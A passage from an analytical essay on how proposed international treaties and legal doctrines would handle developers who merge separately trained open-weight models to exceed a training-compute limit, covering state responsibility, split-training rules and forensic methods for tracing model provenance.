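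The inspectors might be able to fill the gap in practice, because the draft doesn't confine them to a list of reasons for refusing a run or requiring changes. They could presumably approve C's run on condition that C kept the weights private. The technical body can also ask for the finished models and have them tested. If it had both B's and C's models, it could average them in minutes and see what D would get. But the draft provides for these tests to help the technical body decide whether to revise the thresholds, and gives it no express power to stop a developer from publishing a finished model.

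*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would make this harder. An international agency would review the runs instead of American and Chinese inspectors, and a run would count as approved if the agency neither responded nor asked for more time within 30 days. The agency would not share information about declared runs unless it found a violation, so B's and C's states might never learn that their developers were extending the same base.

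#### A ban on possession and use

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* would require much more of D's state. States would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a threshold that also starts at 10^24 FLOP. This ban applies to systems, so it doesn't matter whether D conducted a training run. The threshold depends on the compute "required to develop" a system, and D's model required the training that A, B and C did. But the draft doesn't mention merging, so D's state could argue that D needed only the compute for the averaging.

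The same draft has a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, above which states must make developers and users show that they are following suitable safeguards. The models of A, B and C are all far above it. One of the suggested safeguards is information security, which is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights. A state that allowed open release above this threshold might be in breach before D had done anything.

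| State | Draft by Scher and colleagues | *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| A's, B's and C's | Report each run and wait for approval | Require safeguards from developers and users |
| D's | No duty specific to the merge | Ban the merged model, if the parents' compute counts |
| Any party where people download D's model | No duty specific to the merge | Ban possession and use, if the parents' compute counts |

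A ban on possession closes the gap but has serious drawbacks. Every party would have to forbid its residents to keep a file that looks much like any other, and might have to search private computers to enforce the ban. A state could probably meet its duty by passing the ban and enforcing it with reasonable care, since the duty is to prohibit possession, not to guarantee that nobody has a copy.

Other proposals concentrate on hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, four of which include official approval before training. Their tables list no policies on released weights, partly because they chose to study how to control hardware, so some of the proposals may deal with weights elsewhere. But approval before training has the same weakness in any treaty, because D doesn't train.

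### Helping another state to break the rules

A state that publishes weights, or allows their publication, might be responsible for helping someone else exceed the limit. Article 16 of the Commission's articles covers a state that aids or assists another state in a wrongful act. The assisting state must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* adds, from the Commission's commentary, that the assisting state must intend to help with the act and that the act must take place. The help needn't have been essential.

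*Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan, 2016) gives the example of countries that did not join the 2003 invasion of Iraq but let the invading forces cross their airspace or territory. Permission alone can therefore raise the issue of assistance, which is relevant to governments that approve training runs.

Article 16 still fits D's merge badly because it covers help to another state, and D is a private party. Lawyers have debated whether it should also cover help to armed groups, a question analysed in Just Security, but its wording doesn't extend that far. D's state might commit its own wrongful act by failing to regulate D, but A's state doesn't assist that failure by letting A publish a base model.

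The article becomes more relevant if D is a government laboratory. Suppose A is a public institute, the treaty bans models whose deduplicated count is above the limit, and D's government announces that it will merge two descendants of A's model. If A's government then sent D an improved version of the base to help with the merge, there would be a serious case against it. If A had instead published the weights a year earlier for anyone to download, its government would not have known about the merge or intended to help with it.

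#### How much a state has to know

Governments disagreed about the knowledge requirement when the International Law Commission was finishing the articles. The Commission's compilation of their comments shows that the Nordic countries wanted to delete it, the Netherlands proposed "knows or should have known", and the United Kingdom and South Korea asked for clarification. The compilation also records doubt that a state bears the risk of how others will use its aid. The Commission kept the requirement of actual knowledge, but lawyers still dispute how much knowledge or intent is necessary, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Aiding and Assisting*.

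The Dutch wording would have made a difference to the United States and China under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The two countries' inspectors would have the compute figures for all three runs (8.5, 0.9 and 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP), so one could argue that both governments should have known that a merge of B's and C's models would exceed 10^24 FLOP. But they wouldn't know that anyone was going to make one, and under the text as adopted, that lack of knowledge probably protects them.

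#### The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

Arms-control treaties have broader rules on assistance. In Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states with nuclear weapons promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a state without them to make or acquire them. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes beyond help to states. Its parties promise not to help anyone do what it forbids, and they must extend its prohibitions to private people and companies on their territory, as the United States did with an implementation act in 1998.

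Scher and colleagues quote the nuclear treaty's promise not to assist and consider it too weak for their purpose. For released weights, however, that promise is broader in one respect than their own text, which bans assistance only with prohibited research. If a compute treaty copied the chemical convention's wording and also banned models above the limit, a public institute that gave D the parent models for a known merge would put its state in breach, whether D was a government or a hobbyist.

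A general ban on assistance would still raise the question of what the institute knew. The older treaties partly avoid this question by controlling particular items. Nuclear suppliers may not export equipment specially designed for processing fissile material to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply, and the chemical convention restricts listed precursors, the chemicals used to make weapons. An official only has to check whether the item is on the list. A compute treaty could list weights trained with more than, say, half the compute limit and require approval before anyone published them.

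The comparison is imperfect because precursors are physical substances that get used up and that suppliers ship to known customers, whereas anyone can download published weights. Export licences can't be granted customer by customer for a public download, so putting the weights on the control list would amount to deciding whether A, B and C may publish at all.

### When several states are responsible

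Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can hold each of them responsible. The injured state can't recover more than its loss, and a state that pays may seek a contribution from the others. This rule would fit a case where two governments jointly ran a laboratory that merged models above the limit.

The four states in the example would more often commit separate wrongs. B's state might fail to report a run, and D's might ignore a complaint about the merge. Article 47 wouldn't apply to these separate breaches, even if they contributed to the same harm, but an injured state could still bring a claim against each state for its own breach. The International Court of Justice recalled its earlier judgment about the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it had said that courts should sometimes divide responsibility for an injury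 among those who caused it.

Training compute would be a poor basis for dividing responsibility among the states. A's state has 83 per cent of the compute on its territory but would owe nothing if it had reported the run and regulated A properly, while D's state has almost none and might owe a great deal. The court's distinction between emissions and the failure to regulate them helps here because it makes fault the starting point.

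States that had suffered no damage might also be able to complain. The court held that every party to the main climate treaties has a legal interest in the others' compliance, since the treaties protect something they all share. A party that wasn't harmed can demand that a breach stop, but it can't claim compensation for itself. The parties to a treaty against superintelligence would have a similar common interest, so any of them could probably object if D's state openly tolerated prohibited merges. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could then call for measures such as extra monitoring or sanctions.

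### States outside the treaty

A treaty doesn't bind a state that hasn't joined it, so if D's state stayed outside, it could let D merge any weights without breaching the compute limit. Article 16 wouldn't help much. D's state would commit no wrong for other states to assist. If A's state were the outsider instead, Article 16 wouldn't cover its assistance, because the merge wouldn't have been wrongful if A's state had made it.

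Customary law might fill part of the gap. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment binds all states, including those outside the climate treaties. By analogy, an outside state might be argued to have breached a similar duty if it knowingly let developers release a model that was likely to cause serious damage abroad. But that duty would concern the harm, and wouldn't bind states to a limit of 10^24 FLOP that they had never accepted.

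Scher and colleagues would put pressure on outsiders mainly through hardware. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making them. A state that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters or make them unusable. These measures would do a lot to stop an outsider from training a base like A's, but very little to stop it from merging a base it had already downloaded. The withdrawal article has no requirements for copies of weights.

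As a last resort, the draft would allow cyber operations and military strikes against activities aimed at developing superintelligence, including in states outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. Many international lawyers would reject that argument for a threat short of an imminent armed attack, and the parties' agreement that such strikes aren't aggression wouldn't bind an outside state. Force would also be useless against a merge, because there is no large data centre to disable, and once D has uploaded the file, destroying D's computer wouldn't undo the release.

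If D published the model from an outside state, people in every party could download it. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no rule against their using it unless it counts as superintelligence. Miotti and Wasil's draft would require the parties to ban its possession and use within their jurisdictions, wherever D had made it, if the parents' compute counted toward the limit. The parties could require platforms in their own jurisdictions to remove the model, but they couldn't require anything of a platform in D's state.

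## When do separate releases count as one concealed training effort?

Suppose A, B, C and D had agreed in advance to divide the work. To treat them as one developer, a regulator would have to show that their releases, each lawful on its own, were parts of a common plan to produce a model above the compute limit.

The effect of treating the releases as one effort depends on how the law counts compute. Under the deduplicated count, D's model is over 10^24 FLOP even if nobody planned it, but a plan could make A, B and C responsible for the merged model as well as their own. If the law counts only the compute each developer used, no developer has exceeded the limit, and adding their compute together is the only way to find a breach.

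### What a rule could require

A rule against split training could require a common plan, contributions designed to fit together, intent to avoid the limit, or some combination.

A common plan means the developers agreed, formally or not, that somebody would combine their work. Expecting a merge isn't enough, since anyone who publishes weights should expect one.

Developers can design their contributions to fit together by training them to be easier to combine, for example by all leaving the same layers of a base model unchanged. They can do this without knowing who will use the result. They can also agree to split the work without designing their contributions to fit, because averaging the weights of models trained from the same base often works well anyway.

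Intent to avoid the limit means that the developers divided the training because one developer couldn't lawfully have done it all. Knowing that the total will exceed the limit isn't enough. For example, a group might know and publish the total but have divided the work because its members aren't allowed to share their data.

The conspirators may have done very little of the training. Suppose B, C and D conspire and start from a base model that A published a year earlier for anyone to download. Together the three use 1.8×10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the limit, so a rule that counted only their compute would miss them. To catch them, the rule would have to count A's training toward the total without making A responsible for the plan.

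### Why researchers train models in separate parts

A large training run normally needs many chips that are available at the same time and constantly exchange results, which is expensive. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method meant to avoid most of this exchange. The researchers train one "seed" model on mixed text, copy it, and train each copy on a different kind of text, such as legal or scientific writing. The copies exchange nothing while they train. The researchers then either combine the copies' predictions or average their weights into a single model.

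They tested this with eight copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, spending half the compute on the seed. Combining the copies' predictions gave an average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 14.6 over sixteen kinds of text, against 16.3 for an ordinary model trained with the same compute. A set of 64 copies did about as well as an ordinary model that took 2.5 times as much processor time. The combinations performed well only when the training data was divided by subject rather than at random. A regulator should therefore give little weight to the fact that B chose mathematics and C chose law.

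Li, Gururangan and colleagues also hoped that groups with different budgets would pool their models into a shared one, which amounts to a planned merge. Later researchers have adapted the method. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) joins the copies into one mixture-of-experts model and then trains that model further. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) divides the work by language.

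#### FlexOlmo

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, separated the training for a different reason. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help hospitals, financial firms and others that hold useful data but can't share them. Each data owner downloads the same public model and adds a new expert block next to the existing one. The owner uses its own data to train the new block and its own piece of the router, the component that decides which blocks handle each fragment of text. The rest of the model stays frozen. Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the blocks work together later without the owners exchanging any data.

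In a test with four blocks, for general text, mathematics, code and educational text, the combined model averaged 46.7 on 24 tasks, against 36.9 for the public model alone. Without the training that makes the blocks fit together, the average was 38.8. Plain averaging of separately trained models gave 39.6, or 42.2 when the proportions were adjusted to each test question. Designing the parts to fit together clearly helps, but merging can still bring some gain for models that were not designed for it.

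The full version has eight blocks. Its public model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 4.2×10^22 FLOP by the standard approximation. Each added block was trained on 50 billion tokens, or roughly 5 per cent as much. The whole project therefore used about 6 per cent of the limit in the example. The same research team trained every block, mostly on datasets that stood in for private ones, so the results show that the design works but not that separate organisations would use it.

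FlexOlmo's users can switch blocks off, for instance to exclude data that they have no permission to use. This would complicate a compute limit. If B and C published their work as blocks for A's base, a user who loaded both would have a model trained with a total of 1.03×10^24 FLOP. A user who left out C's block would have one trained with 9.4×10^23 FLOP, which is under the limit. There might be no merged file to ban, and whoever loaded the blocks would be the merging party.

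#### Training across several data centres

Developers also have ordinary reasons to spread one training run over several sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* says that finding two gigawatts of electricity in each of five places may be easier than finding ten gigawatts in one, and that universities with a few hundred chips each could pool them. The essay also warns that a developer could use decentralized training to hide the full scale of its computing.

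Training one model across several sites is legally easier to classify than merging. The sites exchange updates throughout and produce one set of weights, so almost any definition would treat this as one training run. With Branch-Train-Merge, the copies have no contact until they finish training, so an inspector at any one site would find what looks like a complete and separate run.

### Four versions of the example

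In the simplest case, D is a stranger who finds B's and C's models online and averages them. B and C did not plan this, and the averaging works only because both models descend from A's. D may well want to get round the limit, but that isn't evidence that the others did.

In another version, B and C have never been in touch but follow the same public recipe. Each might train a block as Shi and colleagues describe, hoping that somebody will find it useful. The blocks are designed to fit together, but B and C have no common plan. *Unravelling a Paradox of Shared Responsibility*, a work on international law, makes a similar distinction for states. One state's conduct may depend on what others do, or make it easier, without the states acting in concert.

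The recipe's stated purpose could change this. If its author writes that the aim is a model no single developer could lawfully train, and invites people to contribute parts, then B and C arguably join a plan by contributing, even if they have never spoken to each other.

Suppose A, B and C run an open research project. They have a common plan to merge their models and design the parts to fit. They announce the merge, publish their training compute, and name D as the one who will do it. They divided the training because B and C hold private data, not to avoid the limit. It would be reasonable to call the project one training effort, but they haven't concealed anything.

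In the last version, the four secretly agree to divide the training because none of them could lawfully do all of it.

| Version | Common plan | Designed to fit together | Intent to avoid the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger merges independent releases | No | No | Not among A, B and C |
| Developers follow the same public recipe | No | Yes | No, unless the recipe has that purpose |
| An open project announces its merge | Yes | Yes | No |
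| Developers secretly divide the work | Yes | Usually | Yes |

Design is the least useful of these elements for telling the cases apart. Innocent developers who follow a recipe meet it, while conspirators may not if they only fine-tune the same base. It could support other evidence of a plan but would be a poor legal test by itself.

### Composite acts

Article 15 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) covers breaches that consist of a series of actions or omissions "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs with the act that completes the series, and it then counts as having begun with the first. Genocide is a standard example because it consists of a campaign rather than a single act.

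Article 15 seems to suit a plan in which every release is lawful and only the total isn't, but it applies only if another rule defines the total as wrongful. The commentary in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* explains that the articles aren't meant to define the content of states' obligations. If a treaty limits each training run but has no rule on several runs together, Article 15 doesn't apply to the total.

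The article also concerns a series of acts by one state. It could apply if one government had three of its own institutes train the parts. If the states of A, B and C each allowed one release, none of them has committed a series of acts.

Dating the breach from the first act could be unfair too. If an institute published a base model in January and its government thought of the merge only in June, the January release was not part of any plan. A treaty could avoid this by starting the series of acts when the plan was made.

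### Concerted action by several states

Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and other international lawyers have proposed a rule for states that act together. Under Principle 7 of their *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2020), a state would share responsibility if it knowingly acts in concert with another state that commits a wrongful act, and both contribute to the same indivisible injury. States act in concert when each takes part in a course of conduct "with a view to achieving agreed goals". This requires some coordination, which can be informal. One of their examples is the air strikes that the United States, Britain, France and Canada carried out in Libya in 2011, before NATO took command.

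The agreed goal can be lawful, as long as one of the states commits a wrongful act while pursuing it. An open project run by four governments could therefore be concerted action even if its only purpose was medical research. Unlike the rule on assistance, the principle requires no minimum contribution, so the state behind B couldn't avoid responsibility because it supplied only 9 per cent of the compute. It is enough that a state knew or should have known the circumstances of the wrongful act. The lawyers chose that standard partly because intent can be impossible to prove when governments act in secret.

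This is the closest match in international law to a planned merge, because it covers states that together produce a result none could have produced alone. But the principles aren't binding, courts have rarely ruled on concerted action, and the International Law Commission's articles contain no such provision. The principle also applies only to states and international organisations. If A, B, C and D are private companies, their agreement isn't an agreement between their governments, so the ordinary rules on attribution and due diligence apply.

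Exceeding a compute limit may not count as an injury either. The October 2019 text of the principles excludes purely legal injury, which consists only of the breach itself. If D's model contributed to a cyberattack, the victim could have a claim against every state in the plan. If the model caused no harm beyond the breach, each state could still be responsible for its own breach, but these principles on shared responsibility wouldn't apply.

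### Treaty clauses against circumvention

Some treaties prohibit attempts to get round them. In SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, each side promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". A similar clause in a compute treaty would cover a government that arranged for laboratories in two other countries to train the parts of a model it wasn't allowed to train itself.

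SALT II did not define circumvention, however, and the United States assured its NATO allies that the clause would not disturb their existing cooperation. Under a compute treaty, governments would have the same argument about research partnerships, each describing its own as ordinary science. The SALT II clause also covered only the two governments' own conduct, and a similar clause would do little about private developers who planned together without any government's involvement. SALT II never entered into force, although both sides said for several years that they would respect its limits.

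Under a related rule for international organisations, a state can be responsible if it uses an organisation to avoid its own obligations. In the *Guiding Principles*, Nollkaemper and colleagues extend this idea to states that work through other states. That might cover governments that set up a joint institute to perform a merge, but again not private developers.

#### A rule for chips but not for models

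The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has detailed rules against splitting up hardware. Under Article V, states may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to keep a large group out of monitored facilities or to bring it below the size at which monitoring applies. The article also bars anyone from moving smaller groups between sites to defeat monitoring. The definition of a group also helps, because it includes chips in different places if they are networked to work on a task together.

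None of the fifteen articles has an equivalent for models. The closest is Article VIII, which restricts research. One sentence in it bans methods optimised to evade the compute thresholds, which is closer to a test of purpose. The same sentence restricts distributed training methods that "would enable" the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, which is a test of effect. Further work on Branch-Train-Merge might meet the test of effect, whatever its purpose, but B and C could still use the existing method.

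Article X prohibits deliberate concealment that impedes other states' satellites and similar means of verification. A private agreement between developers doesn't obviously impede these, especially if the developers have declared every run honestly. The article also protects people who report evasion of verification. That protection might help expose a secret agreement, but it wouldn't make the agreement unlawful.

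A more basic problem with the draft is that one company could do all the work of A, B, C and D without breaking the limits on training. The limits apply to each run separately, whoever carries it out, and all three runs are below them. Inspectors might refuse to approve the runs, but the company would not need three other developers to conceal its role. Treating the four developers as one therefore achieves nothing unless the treaty also adds up the training that went into each model.

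If the treaty did that, a rule like Article V would be easy to draft. It could forbid developers to split a model's training among several runs or organisations to keep it below a threshold. The rule would be harder to enforce than one for chips, because an inspector can find out whether two groups of chips are connected, but B's and C's models have no traceable connection until somebody merges them.

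### The coordinator of a consortium

EU law has a partial answer for open projects. The European Commission gives the example of a consortium that has several people or organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market. The coordinator is usually the provider, but the consortium itself might be, depending on the circumstances.

In the open version of the example, whoever coordinates A, B, C and D would probably be the provider of the merged model and would have to include the parent models' compute in its total. This also avoids much of the difficulty with the one-third rule for downstream modifiers, because the Commission describes a modifier as distinct from the original provider and "not acting on its behalf". If D merges the models for the consortium, D is doing part of the consortium's development work, so it shouldn't matter how little compute the merge takes.

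The example is less useful against a secret agreement. The conspirators won't have named a coordinator, so the Commission would have to work out who was in charge. An organiser who stays hidden and has D publish the model under D's name could also argue that D alone is the provider.

Even when the rule works, it normally makes only one party responsible. The coordinator must assess the merged model, but A, B and C have no duties for it. This is sensible for paperwork but too weak against developers who deliberately divided their training to avoid a prohibition, because they could choose the member with the least to lose as coordinator.

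### Parallel conduct in competition law

Competition authorities have long had to distinguish companies that behave alike from companies that coordinate. EU law prohibits a "concerted practice", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even without an agreement. Firms may still watch their rivals and adapt independently.

In the *Wood Pulp* case, producers from several countries had announced similar prices at about the same times, and the European Commission inferred that they were colluding. The Court of Justice disagreed in 1993, holding that parallel conduct proves collusion only if collusion is the only plausible explanation. Experts appointed by the court had found another explanation, which was that buyers and sellers in that market passed on price information quickly and a few large producers could easily follow each other.

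Applied to models, this test would protect developers who follow a public recipe. It would also stop a regulator from relying too heavily on compute figures as evidence of concealment. The limit itself is a plausible explanation for why B's and C's models are each just 6 per cent below it, since developers who want the most capable model that the law allows will all stop slightly below the same figure.

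The Court of Justice took a stricter view of shared invitations in *Eturas* (2016). The administrator of a Lithuanian booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that sending the message didn't by itself prove that the agencies had read it. But if they knew of it, a national court could presume that they had joined in, unless they publicly distanced themselves or otherwise rebutted the presumption. That reasoning would fit a recipe that openly invites people to exceed the compute limit by training parts separately. B would be in a weak position if it had read the invitation, sent in its model and raised no objection.

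The analogy is limited because competition law requires rivals to decide independently, whereas open-source developers have no such duty and routinely cooperate for good reasons. A compute law could borrow the standard of proof from *Wood Pulp*, but it would have to define for itself which kinds of cooperation are wrong. The standard would also be hard to meet, because research like FlexOlmo provides an ordinary explanation for almost any division of work. A regulator would rarely win without direct evidence of an agreement, such as messages between the developers.

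### Laws against splitting payments

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Splitting a payment "for the purpose of evading" the report is a federal crime called structuring. The parallel with training compute is close, because each small payment would be lawful if made for a different reason.

Waldemar Ratzlaf had $100,000 in cash to put towards a casino debt. After learning that cash transactions over $10,000 had to be reported, he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than that amount to avoid the reports. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution hadn't proved that he knew splitting the payments was itself illegal. Later that year, Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge. A law on split training should likewise treat intent to avoid the compute limit as enough, whether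 or not the developers knew of a separate rule against splitting.

Banks also apply a simpler rule that doesn't depend on the depositor's purpose. If a bank knows that several cash deposits on the same day are by or for the same person, it must add them together and file a report if the total is above $10,000. Exceeding that amount is not in itself an offence. This seems a good model for an open training project, which could be required to declare its combined compute without being accused of evasion.

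However, both rules work best when the money belongs to one person. A, B, C and D each own their work and have their own reasons for publishing it. The law on payments can apply to several people who act for one customer, so it is a reasonable analogy for the secret agreement, but it does not address independent developers whose models a stranger later combines.

The enforcement of these laws also shows the risk of inferring a purpose from a pattern. The Internal Revenue Service seized the bank accounts of some small businesses because of repeated deposits below $10,000, and some of the owners had innocent explanations. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money from an illegal source or money that someone had structured to hide another crime.

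### A test of intent or a test of effect

A test of intent would cover only the secret agreement and perhaps people who knowingly answer an invitation to evade the limit, leaving out ordinary research. But the same conduct can have a lawful purpose, and developers who want to hide a bad one can describe their project in much the same words Shi and colleagues use for theirs. Developers may also have mixed motives. A hospital group might divide its training mainly for privacy and also be pleased to avoid needing a permit, and it isn't clear whether that should count.

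A test of effect would treat releases as one effort whenever a merge of them exceeds the limit. It's much easier to apply, because the regulator needs only the compute figures and the models' ancestry. But it would include the stranger's merge, making A, B and C part of an effort they had never heard of. This would bring back the strict responsibility that leaves a base developer no safe way to publish. For example, Akiba and colleagues merged three models based on Mistral-7B. If their combined compute had exceeded a limit, the makers of all three would have belonged to a single effort.

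A better rule might use the objective parts of both tests. It would treat developers as a single developer if they agreed, in any form, to have their work combined, and if each knew or should have known that the total would exceed the limit. The regulator wouldn't have to prove why they divided the training. The open project and the secret agreement would each count as one effort, but the stranger's merge and the innocent use of a recipe wouldn't.

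An open joint project and a concealed one shouldn't have the same consequences. The open project would have to declare its total compute and seek whatever approval a single developer would need. If the limit were an outright prohibition, the project would have to stay below it. Developers who hid their agreement or lied about it would face penalties in addition to these requirements. Intent would affect only how severe the penalty should be.

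Some projects have no fixed size. Shi and colleagues went from four blocks to eight by adding more, and a community might do the same over several years. Suppose each new block takes 5 per cent as much compute as A's base, roughly the proportion in FlexOlmo. Three blocks would keep the total at about 9.8×10^23 FLOP, and the fourth would take it to 1.02×10^24. It would be unfair to penalise the first contributor for a total that nobody had planned. But the coordinator, or whoever adds the fourth block, can calculate the total and should have to stop or ask for approval.

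If the conspirators planned to make the larger model available, their agreed work should count as complete once they publish the last necessary part. If the rule required them to merge the models themselves, they could publish the parts and leave the averaging, which takes almost no effort, to the public.

One objection is that this rule favours silence. A project that announces its merge has to declare the total, while developers who publish compatible parts and say nothing may escape. This is a real drawback, because it could discourage the openness that makes a project easy to supervise. It would be smaller if the law also applied the deduplicated count to whoever performs the merge, because silence would then protect A, B and C but not D. A regulator could reduce it further by deciding quickly on projects that declare their plans early, and by not treating a declared plan as evidence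 of evasion.

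## What evidence could show where the weights came from and whether the releases were planned together?

A regulator investigating D's model would have to prove both that B's and C's models went into it and that the developers had agreed to combine them. Researchers have made a lot of progress on showing which models went into a merge, but proving an agreement still depends mostly on ordinary evidence such as messages and witnesses.

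### Comparing the weights

Uploaders often don't say where a model came from. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and its field for naming a base model is optional and unverified. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 60 per cent of the models had no documented parent.

If the weights are public, an investigator can test whether two models have a common ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the fact that a network's hidden units have no natural order. The investigator shuffles the units of one model and checks how closely it still matches the other. If the two models started from separate random weights, the match should be about as close as before. If one descends from the other, their units line up until shuffling destroys the match. The test produces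 a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least as closely as the original pair.

The researchers tried this on 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, they identified all 69 that were related, including Llama 2 and a descendant trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. A second version of the test compares individual parts of two models. It identified parts that another model had taken from Mistral-7B, so it might work on a merge like TNG's R1T, which consists of copied blocks.

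Evidence of common ancestry is of limited use to the regulator for D's model, because every descendant of A's base would match it. The same problem affects a test in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which compared the Japanese mathematics merge by Akiba and colleagues with its three known parents. All three similarity scores were well above 0.5, but the parents all descend from Mistral-7B, so another Mistral model not used in the merge might also score well.

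Bin Adil and Aamir get round this by working out the recipe. An averaged model's weights are a weighted sum of its parents' weights, so the investigator can look for the shares that fit best:

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀)

Here y stands for the merged model's weights, x₀ for the base's, and x₁ and x₂ for those of two candidate parents. The shares are β₁ and β₂. Subtracting the base is essential because models from the same base have nearly identical weights. The changes that separate training runs make to those weights are mostly unrelated, so the parents are easy to tell apart once the base is subtracted. The tool needs only a sample of the weights, so it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 gigabytes.

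Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method against merges with published recipes. The published shares for one merge, Monarch-7B, were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For another, whose maker had varied the mixture from layer to layer, the method reproduced the published curve for the attention layers almost exactly. Given B's and C's models, the method should easily show that D used half of each.

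However, the investigator has to suggest the candidates. When the list for one model left out its true parent, the calculation assigned 44 per cent to a grandparent. The calculation could also easily miss a 1 per cent share of C's model, because its largest error for Monarch-7B was about one percentage point. All of C's training would still count towards D's total, though.

The tool can also search for a model's base. In a test, it identified the correct base for all 13 models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with wrong candidates. That is encouraging, but a tool with a false-match rate of 2.8 per cent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making none in 107 comparisons, if the comparisons were independent. At that rate, screening 100,000 unrelated models against A's base would produce about 2,800 false matches. The tool's developers describe a match as "statistical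 consistency, not proof", which seems right for a first screening.

#### Which model came first

Most of these comparisons are symmetric, so they can't distinguish a parent from a child. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third related model to tell which is the parent. The changes in weights from a parent to two of its children point in more or less unrelated directions, because separate training moved the children's weights differently. But the changes from one child to the parent and to the other child point in similar directions, because the route to the sibling leads back towards the parent. On 176 language models in 16 families, this rule picked the right parent in 95.3 per cent of parent-child pairs.

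The rule would fail on D's model, though. D's model is a plain average of B's and C's, so it lies exactly halfway between them, and they are in opposite directions from it. Using the rule with C's model as the third relative would identify D's model as the parent of B's. A platform's upload dates would be a better guide.

#### Disguised and distilled models

People can rearrange a model's weights without changing its behaviour, which defeats some methods of comparing weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a score that common rearrangements don't affect. In controlled tests, the score separated descendants from independent models without error, but those models were tiny, with at most about 30 million parameters. The score was close to zero for distilled models, as it should be, because distillation passes on behaviour and not weights.

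No comparison of weights can therefore trace the Thai merge back to DeepSeek's R1, though the EU's compute count leaves out R1's training anyway.

### Comparing the outputs

If D kept the merged file private and offered the model only as an online service, an investigator could compare its answers with those of the suspected source models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They compare that rate with the rates for unrelated models to allow for coincidence.

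They tested more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the matches they reported were real, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of the real ones. In *Witness Overlap*, Li and colleagues repeated the test on their own collection, and the figures were 99.3 and 91.3 per cent. Asking more questions found more descendants but also produced more false matches, since models with similar training data often agree, as two independent medical models might.

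The procedure looks for the single closest candidate, which suits a fine-tuned model better than a merge. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for several ancestors by removing the closest candidate and testing again until none stands out. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the method found both in 96 per cent of cases and listed 2.1 models on average. Those ancestors were parents and grandparents in a line of descent, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for two parents in a merge. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the risk of missing an ancestor, but a regulator about to accuse somebody should worry more about the risk of wrongly naming a model as one.

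### Marks that owners embed

To make its model easier to recognise, B could train it before release to answer a secret, meaningless string with a chosen word. If D's model gives the same answer to that string, it probably contains B's weights. This test would distinguish B's model from other descendants of A's base, which evidence of common ancestry would not.

Early marks often didn't survive merging. *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024), the first study of the problem, recovered watermarks from high-quality merges less than half the time. Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MergePrint*, then trained a mark to work in a simulated merge, made of the base model plus only a tenth of the owner's changes:

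θ = θ_base + 0.1 × (θ_owner − θ_base)

The owner's mark was still readable when the owner's model made up just 10 per cent of a real merge, and usually when seven models were merged in equal parts. With one merging method, the mark disappeared when the seventh model was added. One merge could carry marks from two different owners. None of the seven unmarked models tested gave the secret answer that identifies a marked model. Most of the tests used models derived from Llama-2-7B.

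The older marks in the same experiments mostly disappeared once the marked model's share of the merge was 50 per cent or less. *DNF* (2026) reports a better result for one of them, which uses rare tokens and was fairly robust in merges of Mistral models. A court would therefore need tests on the kind of model and merge in dispute.

It would also need proof that B chose the string beforehand, which B could provide by depositing the string with a regulator before release. Otherwise B could search for a string that happens to make D's model produce a convenient word. Yamabe and colleagues call their verification procedure somewhat naive and think that using marks as evidence will need further policies. Marks also depend on the owner wanting to be found, so developers who planned a prohibited merge would leave them out.

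### From the model to the people

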